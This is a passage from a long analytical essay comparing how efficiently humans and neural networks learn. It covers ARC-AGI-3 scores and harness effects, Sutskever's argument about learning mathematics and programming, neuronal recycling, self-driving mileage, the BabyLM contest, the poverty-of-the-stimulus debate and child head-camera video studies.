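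ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with 135 small interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, lists the priors in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026): objects persist and can collide or hide one another; shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, or inside one another; and things may fall or bounce, and some pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures, or conventions such as green for "go". In effect, the designers hid meaning, as Dubey and colleagues did, but kept the more general cues.

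The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, takes one action at a time, and is not told the rules or the goal. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. The claim that people can solve every game therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score for a level is

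(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the number taken by a roughly average player among the people who completed that level. A small bonus is possible for beating the human figure. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent. At five times the human figure, the testers stop it. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what it has learned. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

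Under the revised scoring rules that the foundation introduced in April, the best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent. Under the original rules, which compared models with the second-best person, a Google model had the top score, 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

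In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. A system would get this score if it finished every level with equal efficiency and took about 26 per cent more actions than the people. The run covered 55 private games and cost $26,000, about $470 a game. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) gives a second result of 99.9 per cent, almost equal to the human reference.

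The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen and determines what it can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets any model carry forward selected notes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. In July, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarize old material once it ran out of room (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the improved score was 38.3 per cent and that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

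The harness with the better memory seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the test. Such software can greatly improve results on one game without helping on another. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at 0 on a different one. The harness supplied a prior too specific to help elsewhere, as did the artificial genome fitted to handwritten digits.

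### Few actions after a great deal of training

Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that the benchmark's score would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI learning efficiency. The score compares how many actions people and models need in an unfamiliar game, but it leaves out everything the model learned in training. A model could therefore match a person's action count after training on a hundred thousand times as many words as the person has encountered.

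Developers can also prepare a model for the test by having it invent millions of puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this probably happened with the two earlier versions, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by ARC's standard numbering, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 therefore made its private games quite different from the public ones, but developers have known the format since the test's release.

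Some evidence suggests that this affected later scores. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, but The Decoder reports that the model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

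Even so, GPT-6 Astra's results count against the claim that neural networks are inherently slow to learn an unfamiliar game. Training gave the model enough priors to learn new games from about as few actions as people take. Evolution is therefore not the only possible source of such priors, though learning them from data has so far taken an enormous amount of it. All the learning during a game happens in context, so it resembles an adult learning a board game more than a child's development. The scores leave out both the model's training and what the people ARC Prize tested had learned in childhood.

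## Learning skills that evolution never selected for

People playing an unfamiliar video game still rely on sight and on expectations about moving objects, which they share with many other animals. Mathematics and computer programming depend on these much less, and are also recent, since writing is about 5,000 years old and programming less than a century old. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever based an argument on such skills.

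### Sutskever's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution could have given people a detailed prior for a skill only if the skill was useful to their ancestors for a very long time, perhaps millions of years.
2. Sight, hearing and movement were useful for that long, but mathematics and programming did not exist.
3. People nevertheless learn mathematics and programming from little data, and they learn them reliably.
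4. Therefore something other than a detailed prior for these skills explains why people learn them quickly. The likeliest explanation is a better general method of learning.

Sutskever takes this as an indication, though not proof, that people have "better machine learning, period". He also mentions language as a skill that evolution probably doesn't explain, but relies more on the other two. That seems wise, since people have probably been speaking for more than 100,000 years and young children seem especially ready for language.

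He accepts that models already beat the average person at mathematics and programming, but argues that people are better at learning them. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100 hours, and expects the second to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student. He has ideas about a better method but declined to describe them, so nobody else can assess them.

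Premise 3 needs some support, because school mathematics is not obviously quick to learn. A student who spent 5,000 hours on mathematics, including homework and university courses, and read at 250 words a minute throughout would read 75 million words. In 2024 DeepSeek trained a small model, DeepSeekMath, on mathematical web pages containing 120 billion tokens, or about 90 billion words. The model solved 52 per cent of a standard set of competition problems. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics tried 20 of the problems and solved 8 in an hour. On this estimate, a person with somewhat less skill than the model had needed less than a thousandth of the text. One student is weak evidence, and DeepSeek had no reason to use as little text as possible, but the gap is too large for either point to explain fully.

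### Old circuits for new skills

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that people learn to read and calculate by reusing parts of the brain that evolved for related tasks. He calls this neuronal recycling. If he is right, a new skill can rely mostly on old brain structures, which somewhat weakens premise 2.

There is good evidence that reading recycles visual circuits that evolved for other tasks. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. In better readers, an area of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words and slightly less strongly to faces, as if the two were competing for space. Children's mistakes also suggest recycling. Many confuse b with d, because the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing. This helps people recognize a cat whichever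 way it faces, but they have to unlearn it to read.

Some of the machinery we use for reading is older than humans. In 2012 Jonathan Grainger and colleagues taught six baboons to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings. The baboons learned between 81 and 308 words each and were right about three-quarters of the time, though only after tens of thousands of trials.

In 2016, Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians while they judged statements from fields such as algebra and geometry. The active brain areas were largely the same ones that respond to numbers and simple sums, and they hardly overlapped with language areas.

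This shows where the brain does mathematics, but it doesn't explain why people learn it from so little data. An inherited sense of quantity lets people tell 4 from 12, but it has nothing to do with quadratic equations. Monkeys and even fish have a similar sense, yet they don't learn algebra. Programming is even harder to explain by recycling. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that reading computer code mainly engages a network of brain areas that people use for many kinds of demanding problems. If programmers are recycling anything, it seems to be a general ability to solve problems, which is close to Sutskever's conclusion.

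### Skills designed for human learners

Another reply is that people invented writing, notation and programming languages for other people to learn, and kept the versions that learners could manage. Mark Changizi and Shinsuke Shimojo examined about 100 writing systems in 2005 and found that characters average roughly three strokes, regardless of how many characters the system has. Changizi and others later reported that the different ways lines meet are about as common in letters and symbols as in pictures of natural scenes. Scripts therefore seem to have adapted to human vision.

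Notation can greatly affect how fast people learn. Philip Seymour and colleagues tested children across Europe after about a year of learning to read. Finnish children, whose spelling is almost perfectly regular, read 98 per cent of familiar words correctly. Scottish children, who were learning to read English, read 34 per cent correctly, although they were also younger. Andreas Stefik and Susanna Siebert found in 2013 that beginning programmers wrote no more accurate code in Perl, a widely used language, than in a language with randomly chosen keywords, but did better in Python.

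Culture also selects which skills schools teach. Children learn algebra rather than how to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and few people count being unable to do that multiplication as a failure of human learning. Estimates of how quickly people learn new skills are therefore biased if they use only skills that culture has selected. When Dubey and colleagues removed the usual cues from a video game, people took about 11 times as long to finish it.

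Even so, networks train on the same textbooks in the same notation, and on far more of them. Cultural shaping can explain the gap only to the extent that the notation suits people better than it suits networks. This is plausible for the shapes of letters but less so for computer code, which a language model receives as tokens. Careful teaching doesn't seem to explain much either. Knoche points out that children learn most things without a curriculum and that adults become fluent in a language faster through immersion than in a classroom.

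Sutskever's argument still gives a good reason to doubt that people inherit a detailed prior for algebra or Python. It doesn't rule out simpler inherited priors that help with almost everything, and Sutskever suggests one. He recalls a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage. The patient remained articulate and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever infers that emotions shape a person's value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, and that evolution built in this influence. He thinks emotions remain useful in a world very different from the one in which they evolved because they are fairly simple. A programmer who feels uneasy about a clumsy solution may be using an emotional response that evolved long before computers. The argument also leaves open whether the brain has an advantage in size,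 and Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than people think.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of quick human learning, but it is a poor example for Sutskever's argument. People were moving around obstacles long before cars existed, and engineers designed roads, signs and steering wheels to suit human bodies and senses. Sutskever himself says that evolution may have provided much of the vision that driving requires. He believes that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time in his parents' house.

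In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that self-driving systems have needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than a teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. Mileage figures allow a rough check. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person had to supervise at all times, had driven 18 billion miles by late November 2026, including about 7.2 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The table assumes average speeds of 25 miles an hour in cities and 60 elsewhere.

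| Experience | Miles | Hours | Multiple of a teenager's waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's driving practice | 500 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| Teenager's waking life | – | 90,000 | 1 |
| Waymo's first 20 million autonomous miles | 20 million | 800,000 | 9 |
| Waymo without a driver, to June 2026 | 271 million | 11 million | 120 |
| Tesla under supervision, to November 2026 | 18 billion | 470 million | 5,200 |

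Only Tesla's total supports Patel's figure, unless simulated miles are counted. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, and 20 billion would equal the lifetimes of about 9,000 teenagers.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much data a network needed to learn. Tesla's counter adds up the distances that cars report when they park, and it combines many years of old and new software. Most of Waymo's miles came after its cars could drive alone. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, not long after reaching 20 million.

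Tesla has about 66 times Waymo's mileage, but by late November its cars had driven only about 6 million miles without a safety monitor on board. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lasers to measure distances directly and gives its cars detailed maps, which Waymo describes as a powerful "prior". Better sensors and stronger priors may have replaced a lot of driving experience, though regulation and each company's caution also affect how soon it removes the human driver.

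The comparison also doesn't account for how well each learner drives. Waymo calculates that its cars have 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 95 per cent fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body, found a 68 per cent lower rate of police-reportable crashes, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). A teenager with 20 hours of practice is much worse than the average driver. In the United States, teenage drivers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 or over. An average driver is in a serious-injury crash only about once in 5 million miles, so a company also has to drive a very large number of miles just to show that its cars are safer.

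Knoche attributes much of the remaining gap to the computer in the car. A Tesla with the Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, more than 4,000 times as many, though Knoche admits that comparing synapses with parameters is very uncertain. Engineers can train very large models in data centres, but the network that drives the car has to fit on the car's computer, and a small network usually needs more data to reach the same performance. Both companies already train their networks inside learned simulators, so Knoche doubts that the lack of a world model explains the gap.

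Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that version 15 of Tesla's self-driving software has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions. If model size is the main limit, version 15 should need less driving data to reach a given level of safety. Comparing the versions may soon test this, but only partially, because Tesla has changed other things at the same time.

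Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's entire training data is unfair, but he expects every known general algorithm to fail the test described earlier, in which the algorithm gets a teenager's experience before its driving lessons. He rejects the idea that a suitable algorithm exists but is too big for a car or too expensive to run. Knoche replies that the main thing missing is a way to learn a world model that transfers to new places, and that even the right algorithm might not fit in a car. The size of a car's computer can't explain why nobody has shown a network in a data centre learning to drive a simulated car in 20 hours. But companies have had little reason to try, because their goal is a safe car and they can afford the extra data. Byrnes has the better argument on this point, though it depends on an experiment that nobody seems to have done.

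An older comparison comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, after learning from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play, and then playing against versions of itself. DeepMind did not publish a total for the self-play, but Knoche estimates it at 13,300 years from the reported training speed and the average time between actions. That total is spread across 12 agents training at once, so each had about 1,100 years. A person can become competitive in less than a year. However, AlphaStar's designers were not trying to save data, and agents built to learn from less data have since matched people on many Atari games after two hours of play.

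### The same book for a person and a model

An educated adult and a pretrained model both bring a great deal of earlier learning to a new task. Giving both the same materials and test is one way to compare how well they use new data. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues did this in 2023 with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The models received a word list, some translated sentences and passages from a grammar book in their input. Tanzer, who didn't know the language, studied the same materials. The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letter sequences matched a reference translation.

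Tanzer scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang and 51.6 when translating into English. The best models of the time scored 45.8 and 44.7. In 2025 Meta reported 54.0 and 46.4 for its model Llama 4 Maverick, which had half the book in its input. So, at least when translating into Kalamang, a model came close to a person who had studied the language, without any change to its parameters.

This compares models with only one person, on a small set of sentences. Seth Aycock and colleagues also found that almost all of the models' benefit came from the book's translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. People can learn from both explanations and examples, which may be one reason they need fewer examples.

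Models do worse when the new material contains many rules they must apply together. *CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, contains 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of new material, such as invented legal systems, manuals for unfamiliar tools and data from made-up experiments. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. An answer counted only if it met all of a task's requirements, about 17 on average, so many people would probably fail too. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since then suggests that newer models learn better from their input.

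### Making a new skill last

Patel's objection is about skills that a model has to keep. He writes that teaching a model each of these skills takes at least hundreds of human experts, who provide sample answers, write scoring guides and explain their reasoning. He cites job listings for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. The companies that supply such data earn billions of dollars a year.

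These figures show what AI companies buy, not the minimum a model needs. Patel himself points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, which gives it little reason to economize. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. This raised its score on an American mathematics contest from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Training on all 59,000 solutions they had collected raised it only to 16. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of mathematics, so the 1,000 solutions may have taught it mainly to use what it knew.

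Material that a model doesn't already know seems to take far more data to learn. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues tried to teach a small Llama model the contents of 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens. Further training on the texts did not improve its answers to multiple-choice questions about them. The researchers then had a larger model turn the texts into 455 million tokens of discussion, about 350 times the original length. Training on this raised the score from 39 to 56 per cent, where guessing would give 25. A person could read the originals once in about 65 hours and would remember a fair amount.

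This supports Patel's objection for knowledge that is new to the model, but the evidence comes from one small, two-year-old model. The downside also depends on the training method, as the earlier comparison on software-repair tasks showed.

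## Neural networks trained on a child's share of data

Deployed models learn from far more text than any child hears, so we can't tell from their skills whether a child's share would have been enough. Researchers have therefore trained networks on roughly that share, using either a limited amount of text or recordings from video cameras that children wore on their heads. The reasoning is the same as in the chick experiments. If a network with weak priors learns a skill from what a child receives, strong innate knowledge is not necessary for that skill, although children may still have it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the child may have better priors, a better brain, or some input that the network's data lacks.

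### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky and other linguists argue that a general-purpose learner could not learn a language from the amount a child hears. This argument is called the poverty of the stimulus, and the standard example is how English-speaking children learn to ask yes-or-no questions.

A child hears that "The boy is hungry" becomes "Is the boy hungry?" This example fits a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "is" or "can") to the front, but it also fits a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for more complicated sentences. From "The boy who is smiling can swim", the first rule produces "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" and the second produces "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" Children settle on the second rule, although few of the sentences they hear are evidence for one rule over the other.

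Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in five steps:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among several possible ones.
2. The speech that the child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same evidence.
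5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Step 2 can be measured. An earlier estimate was that less than 0.1 per cent of sentences spoken to children directly distinguish the two question rules, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22 per cent in their own collection of text. At the higher rate, a child who hears 10 million words, in sentences of six or seven words, would hear about 3,000 such sentences. Whether that is too few depends on the learner. Step 5 is also stronger than the example requires. Some prior has to favour the second rule, but it could be a general preference for grouping things into units, which would also be useful outside language.

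In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children and tested them on questions where the two rules conflict. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, report that the transformer followed the correct rule in only 26 per cent of cases. The result may depend on the training task, though. Earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned the wrong rule from one set of artificial sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite an experiment in which a network trained to predict words learned the correct rule from the same sentences. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on loss functions, although such successes have mostly come from artificial sentences.

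### The BabyLM contest

Since 2023, the BabyLM contest has tested what neural networks can learn from a child's share of data. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder division. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years.

The BabyLM training text only loosely resembles the language a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that the 100-million-word collection for the first contest included about 4 million words of speech to children and 31 million words of film subtitles. The organisers later raised the share of conversations with children to 29 per cent, and teams may now choose their own text.

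A model may also go through the text more than once. Some early entries did so hundreds of times, which the organisers came to consider implausible for a child. Since 2025 they have allowed up to ten passes. Choshen and colleagues accept some repetition because a child's memories of an experience might keep affecting learning. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers offer no evidence for this substantial assumption about how children learn.

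The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among them agrees 96 per cent of the time. Bazin and colleagues collected these scores:

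| Model | BLiMP score after 10 million words (%) | BLiMP score after 100 million words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, without special methods | 66 | 75 |
| Winner, 2023 | 80 | 85 |
| Winner, 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| Winners, 2025 | 71 | 77 |

Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion tokens, scored 84 per cent in the first contest's comparison. On this test, a good method made up for having roughly ten thousand times less text. The lower scores in 2025 are probably partly due to the limit on repeated passes through the training text. The contest also ranks entries on other tests.

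The 2023 winner learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides, and each of its layers took input from all the earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined this task with ordinary next-word prediction. Both 2025 winners built on GPT-BERT and hid hard-to-predict words more often than easy ones. These methods get more out of each sentence, but they partly rely on the words that come after a hidden word, which a child listening to speech wouldn't have heard yet.

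Most attempts to imitate the order in which children learn have failed. Many teams sorted the text from simple to complex, for example by sentence length or variety of vocabulary, and saw no consistent benefit. Choosing the order according to the model's own progress has worked better. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports a strong relationship between a model's average score and the amount of computation used to train it, even though the text was limited. This somewhat supports the idea that people learn from less data because the brain is a larger learning system. Choshen and colleagues do not limit computation in the current contest, partly because, by some estimates, a child's brain has more computing power than any entry uses.

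Better scores don't necessarily mean more human-like learning. A study from the first contest found that models with higher scores were no better at predicting how people process sentences. The contest now tests models' similarity to people separately. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists comparisons with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn particular words.

The 2026 contest added a division for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led this division when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser had a large language model summarize the English text and translate it into the other two languages. This and two other changes raised their score 11 points above the starting model's. The small model stayed within the word limit, but the large model that prepared its training text had been trained on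 vastly more, so the word count leaves out some of the learning behind the result. This arrangement is less artificial than it sounds, because a parent who simplifies a story for a child has also had a long education.

Work in other languages is starting to show how far the English results generalize. For *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) assembled child-appropriate text in 45 languages, but even after padding the text with subtitles, they found the equivalent of 100 million English words for only nine. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on French got 86 per cent of the pairs right on a test of Quebec French. That test uses different sentences from BLiMP, so the score can't be compared directly with English scores.

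*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a Chinese offshoot of BabyLM, in which 18 teams were each limited to 102 million words. The best entry averaged 61.0 per cent on tests of language understanding. The smallest Qwen 3 model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 57.8 per cent, and an older Chinese model, also trained on far more text than the contest allowed, scored 66.0. These tests probably measure little of what models learn from the extra text.

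The overall winner, BabyDragon, did best on questions about the shapes and sounds of written characters, scoring 91.6 per cent to Qwen's 61.2. Its makers had added nearly 7 million words of facts and examples, including many about characters. The model could apply the facts about pronunciation to new pairs of characters, but its knowledge of how characters are composed depended much more on which characters the facts covered.

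### Patterns that children rarely hear

BLiMP covers mostly common grammar, whereas the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare patterns. Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10 million to 100 million words and tested them on four patterns that linguists often cite. The smaller collections were mostly speech transcripts. One pattern was the question rule. Another was binding, which determines what words like "herself" refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong there. The third pattern involved islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from. This is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong. The last was the contraction "wanna", which works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

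For the 10-million-word version shown below, the researchers removed every sentence they identified as directly demonstrating one of these patterns. GPT-2 has the same design as their larger network but was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, perhaps 7 billion words. Random guessing would again be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Pattern | Network, 10 million words (%) | Network, 100 million words (%) | GPT-2 (%) | Children, from earlier studies (%) |
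|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56 | 52 | 79 | 38 before about four and a half, 80 after |
| Binding | 53 | 73 | 78 | 58 at four, 89 at six |
| Islands | 68 | 82 | 95 | 55 at three to four, 93 at four to five (one type) |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 92 | 44 | no figures by age |

All four scores at 10 million words are reliably above chance, which suggests that the networks learned something from related sentences. Restoring the removed sentences did not consistently improve the scores. The island results count against step 2 of the argument, because the speech that children hear seems to contain useful evidence even without direct examples. The results for questions and binding are very weak evidence, because the scores are only three to six points better than guessing and the one for questions fell as the amount of text grew.

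The gap in efficiency is clearest for binding. A second type of network did slightly better than the one in the table, scoring 76 per cent after 100 million words. At the average Denver rate, a six-year-old has heard about 27 million words, and children of that age get 89 per cent right. The comparison is rough, because the children acted out sentences or produced their own instead of choosing between two. GPT-2, which was trained on much more text, scored only a few points higher than the second network. GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scored above 90 per cent on every version of all four patterns, so a network can learn them, but only after far more training than a child could get.

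It is unclear what children have that these networks lack. Yang and colleagues built three kinds of prior into small networks, but none helped reliably with all four patterns. A child who hears "Daddy hurt himself" usually knows who got hurt, which the words alone don't show. Blind children also learn grammar, so sight isn't essential, but they too can connect a sentence with what is happening around them.

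### What such networks can show about infants

Bazin and colleagues reviewed this research in September 2026 and rejected the claim that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Networks trained on a child's share of text don't consistently reach human scores, and they do worse on the rare patterns that the argument is about. The review also says that existing networks haven't shown that a learner can succeed without innate linguistic knowledge, but that their failure doesn't prove the argument right.

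The review distinguishes this use of a network, as proof of what is possible, from its use as a model of how infants learn. For the second use, the network must match children in its training conditions as well as its scores, and researchers disagree about what a realistic training text would contain. Only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word division used none.

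The kind of text also had surprisingly little effect. Networks trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 per cent on BLiMP whether the text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In Yang and colleagues' study, child-like text gave better results than Wikipedia, but much of the difference came from "wanna", which encyclopedia articles seldom use. Bazin and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that networks and infants learn in different ways. That inference seems weak, because no one has tested how well children would learn language from encyclopedia articles, and children in communities where adults rarely speak to them still learn to talk. The networks' failure to reach children's scores is better evidence that the two learn differently.

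Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic about what language models can contribute. Their paper replies to 25 commentaries on an earlier article, in which they argued that the success of language models should change ideas about innate biases. Linguists have often assumed that a child's prior excludes most grammars and leaves only a few choices. A large network can represent an enormous range of grammars, including ones that no human language uses, but it learns some more easily than others. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases a language learner needs can be soft and that many may be useful for tasks other than language, though they accept that some may be innate and specific to language.

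Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz reply that the distinction between soft and hard constraints makes little sense, because every learner is limited to some fixed set of hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this is true but trivial. In their view, the surprise about large networks is that the limits of this set explain much less of what the networks learn than their preferences among the hypotheses within it.

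Other critics objected that models can also learn "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language follows, such as ones based on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study, which Mahowald co-wrote, in which every impossible version of English was harder for a network to learn than English itself. In another experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian, so the ability to learn such languages may not distinguish models from people.

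Enough text can overcome a soft prior against the correct grammar, but not a hard one. Large models are good evidence that soft priors are enough when a learner has trillions of words. They are much weaker evidence on whether a network's particular priors would be enough for a child, and the results on binding suggest that those priors would not be.

### Video from a child's point of view

Three children wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, producing a collection of recordings called SAYCam. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used 61 hours from one of the children, about 1 per cent of his waking time, to test whether a network could learn what words mean. Those hours yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, mostly from his parents.

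The network learned to give similar outputs for an utterance and a frame from the same moment, and different outputs for mismatched ones. The researchers tested it with a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's recordings, only one of which showed the object. It chose the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent from guessing. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the utterances in training so that they no longer matched the frames, the score fell to about the level of guessing.

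The network had no built-in assumptions about words, such as that a new word probably names a whole object. Its success shows that a learner can pick up the meanings of some common nouns without such assumptions. But it had learned to recognize these objects mainly as they looked in one boy's home. It scored only 35 per cent on pictures of 64 kinds of object on plain backgrounds, whereas two-year-olds easily recognize familiar objects in picture books.

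Emin Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without the words. They tested whether a simple classifier could use the networks' outputs to recognize objects and scenes. On average, the best networks performed about 70 per cent as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Recordings from the other two children gave similar results. Networks trained to fill in missing parts of an image got an object's rough outline and colour right but reproduced the details poorly.

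Whether more video would close the gap seems to depend on the size of the network. In 2021 Orhan estimated that the methods of the time would need at least a million years of human-like visual experience to recognize objects as well as people do, assuming that only the amount of video grew. In 2023 he also increased network size and image resolution, using up to 5,000 hours of video. He estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could match people on ImageNet after 20,000 hours, about as long as a child is awake in the first five years. This would strongly support the idea that the brain's advantage comes from its size, but he was extrapolating well beyond anything he trained.

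Larger collections of recordings have so far given less encouraging results. The first release of BabyView, a collection by Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues, contained 493 hours of sharper video from more children. Networks improved with more of this video but still did much worse than networks trained on carefully selected photographs, especially at visual tasks. In 2025 a team including Long and Frank measured how often speech in these recordings matched what the camera showed. Ideal moments for learning a word, such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view, were much rarer than in the captioned images that AI developers use. Word learning from a single child's recordings does seem repeatable, however. Also in 2025, Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of SAYCam video to train separate networks on each of the three children's recordings, and these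 networks learned to match words with objects.

### What text and video leave out

None of these networks could act and see the results, as a child can, and none had a sense of touch, so they could not learn how heavy a ball is.

People also respond to children. If a toddler points at a dog, a parent may name it just when the toddler most wants to know the word. In 2025 BabyLM had a division in which a small model could learn through exchanges with a larger one, but no entry did better than the best models trained on text alone. This result is weak evidence about how much social interaction helps a child, because there were few entries and written feedback from another program is only slightly like a parent's response.

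Head-camera video helps a network by recording the results of the child's choices about what to look at. The child turned towards faces, moved closer to interesting things and held toys up to look at them. If innate preferences guided some of those choices, as they appear to in newborns, a network trained on the video benefits from the child's priors without having any of its own. Its success can show that a learner doesn't need to start with detailed knowledge of objects, but not that the child could have done without the preferences that shaped the data.

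## Putting priors into networks by simulated evolution and synthetic training

If children need less text than networks because they start with better priors, a network with better priors should need less text too. Some researchers have tried to produce such priors by simulating evolution. Others have trained networks on artificial data designed to teach a particular prior.

### Twenty switches

The best-known simulation of evolution combined with learning, which Wang cites, is in Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). It models an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and which gains an advantage only if every connection is correctly present or absent. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations works, and getting 19 connections right is worth no more than getting none right. Without learning, evolution can find that combination only by chance.

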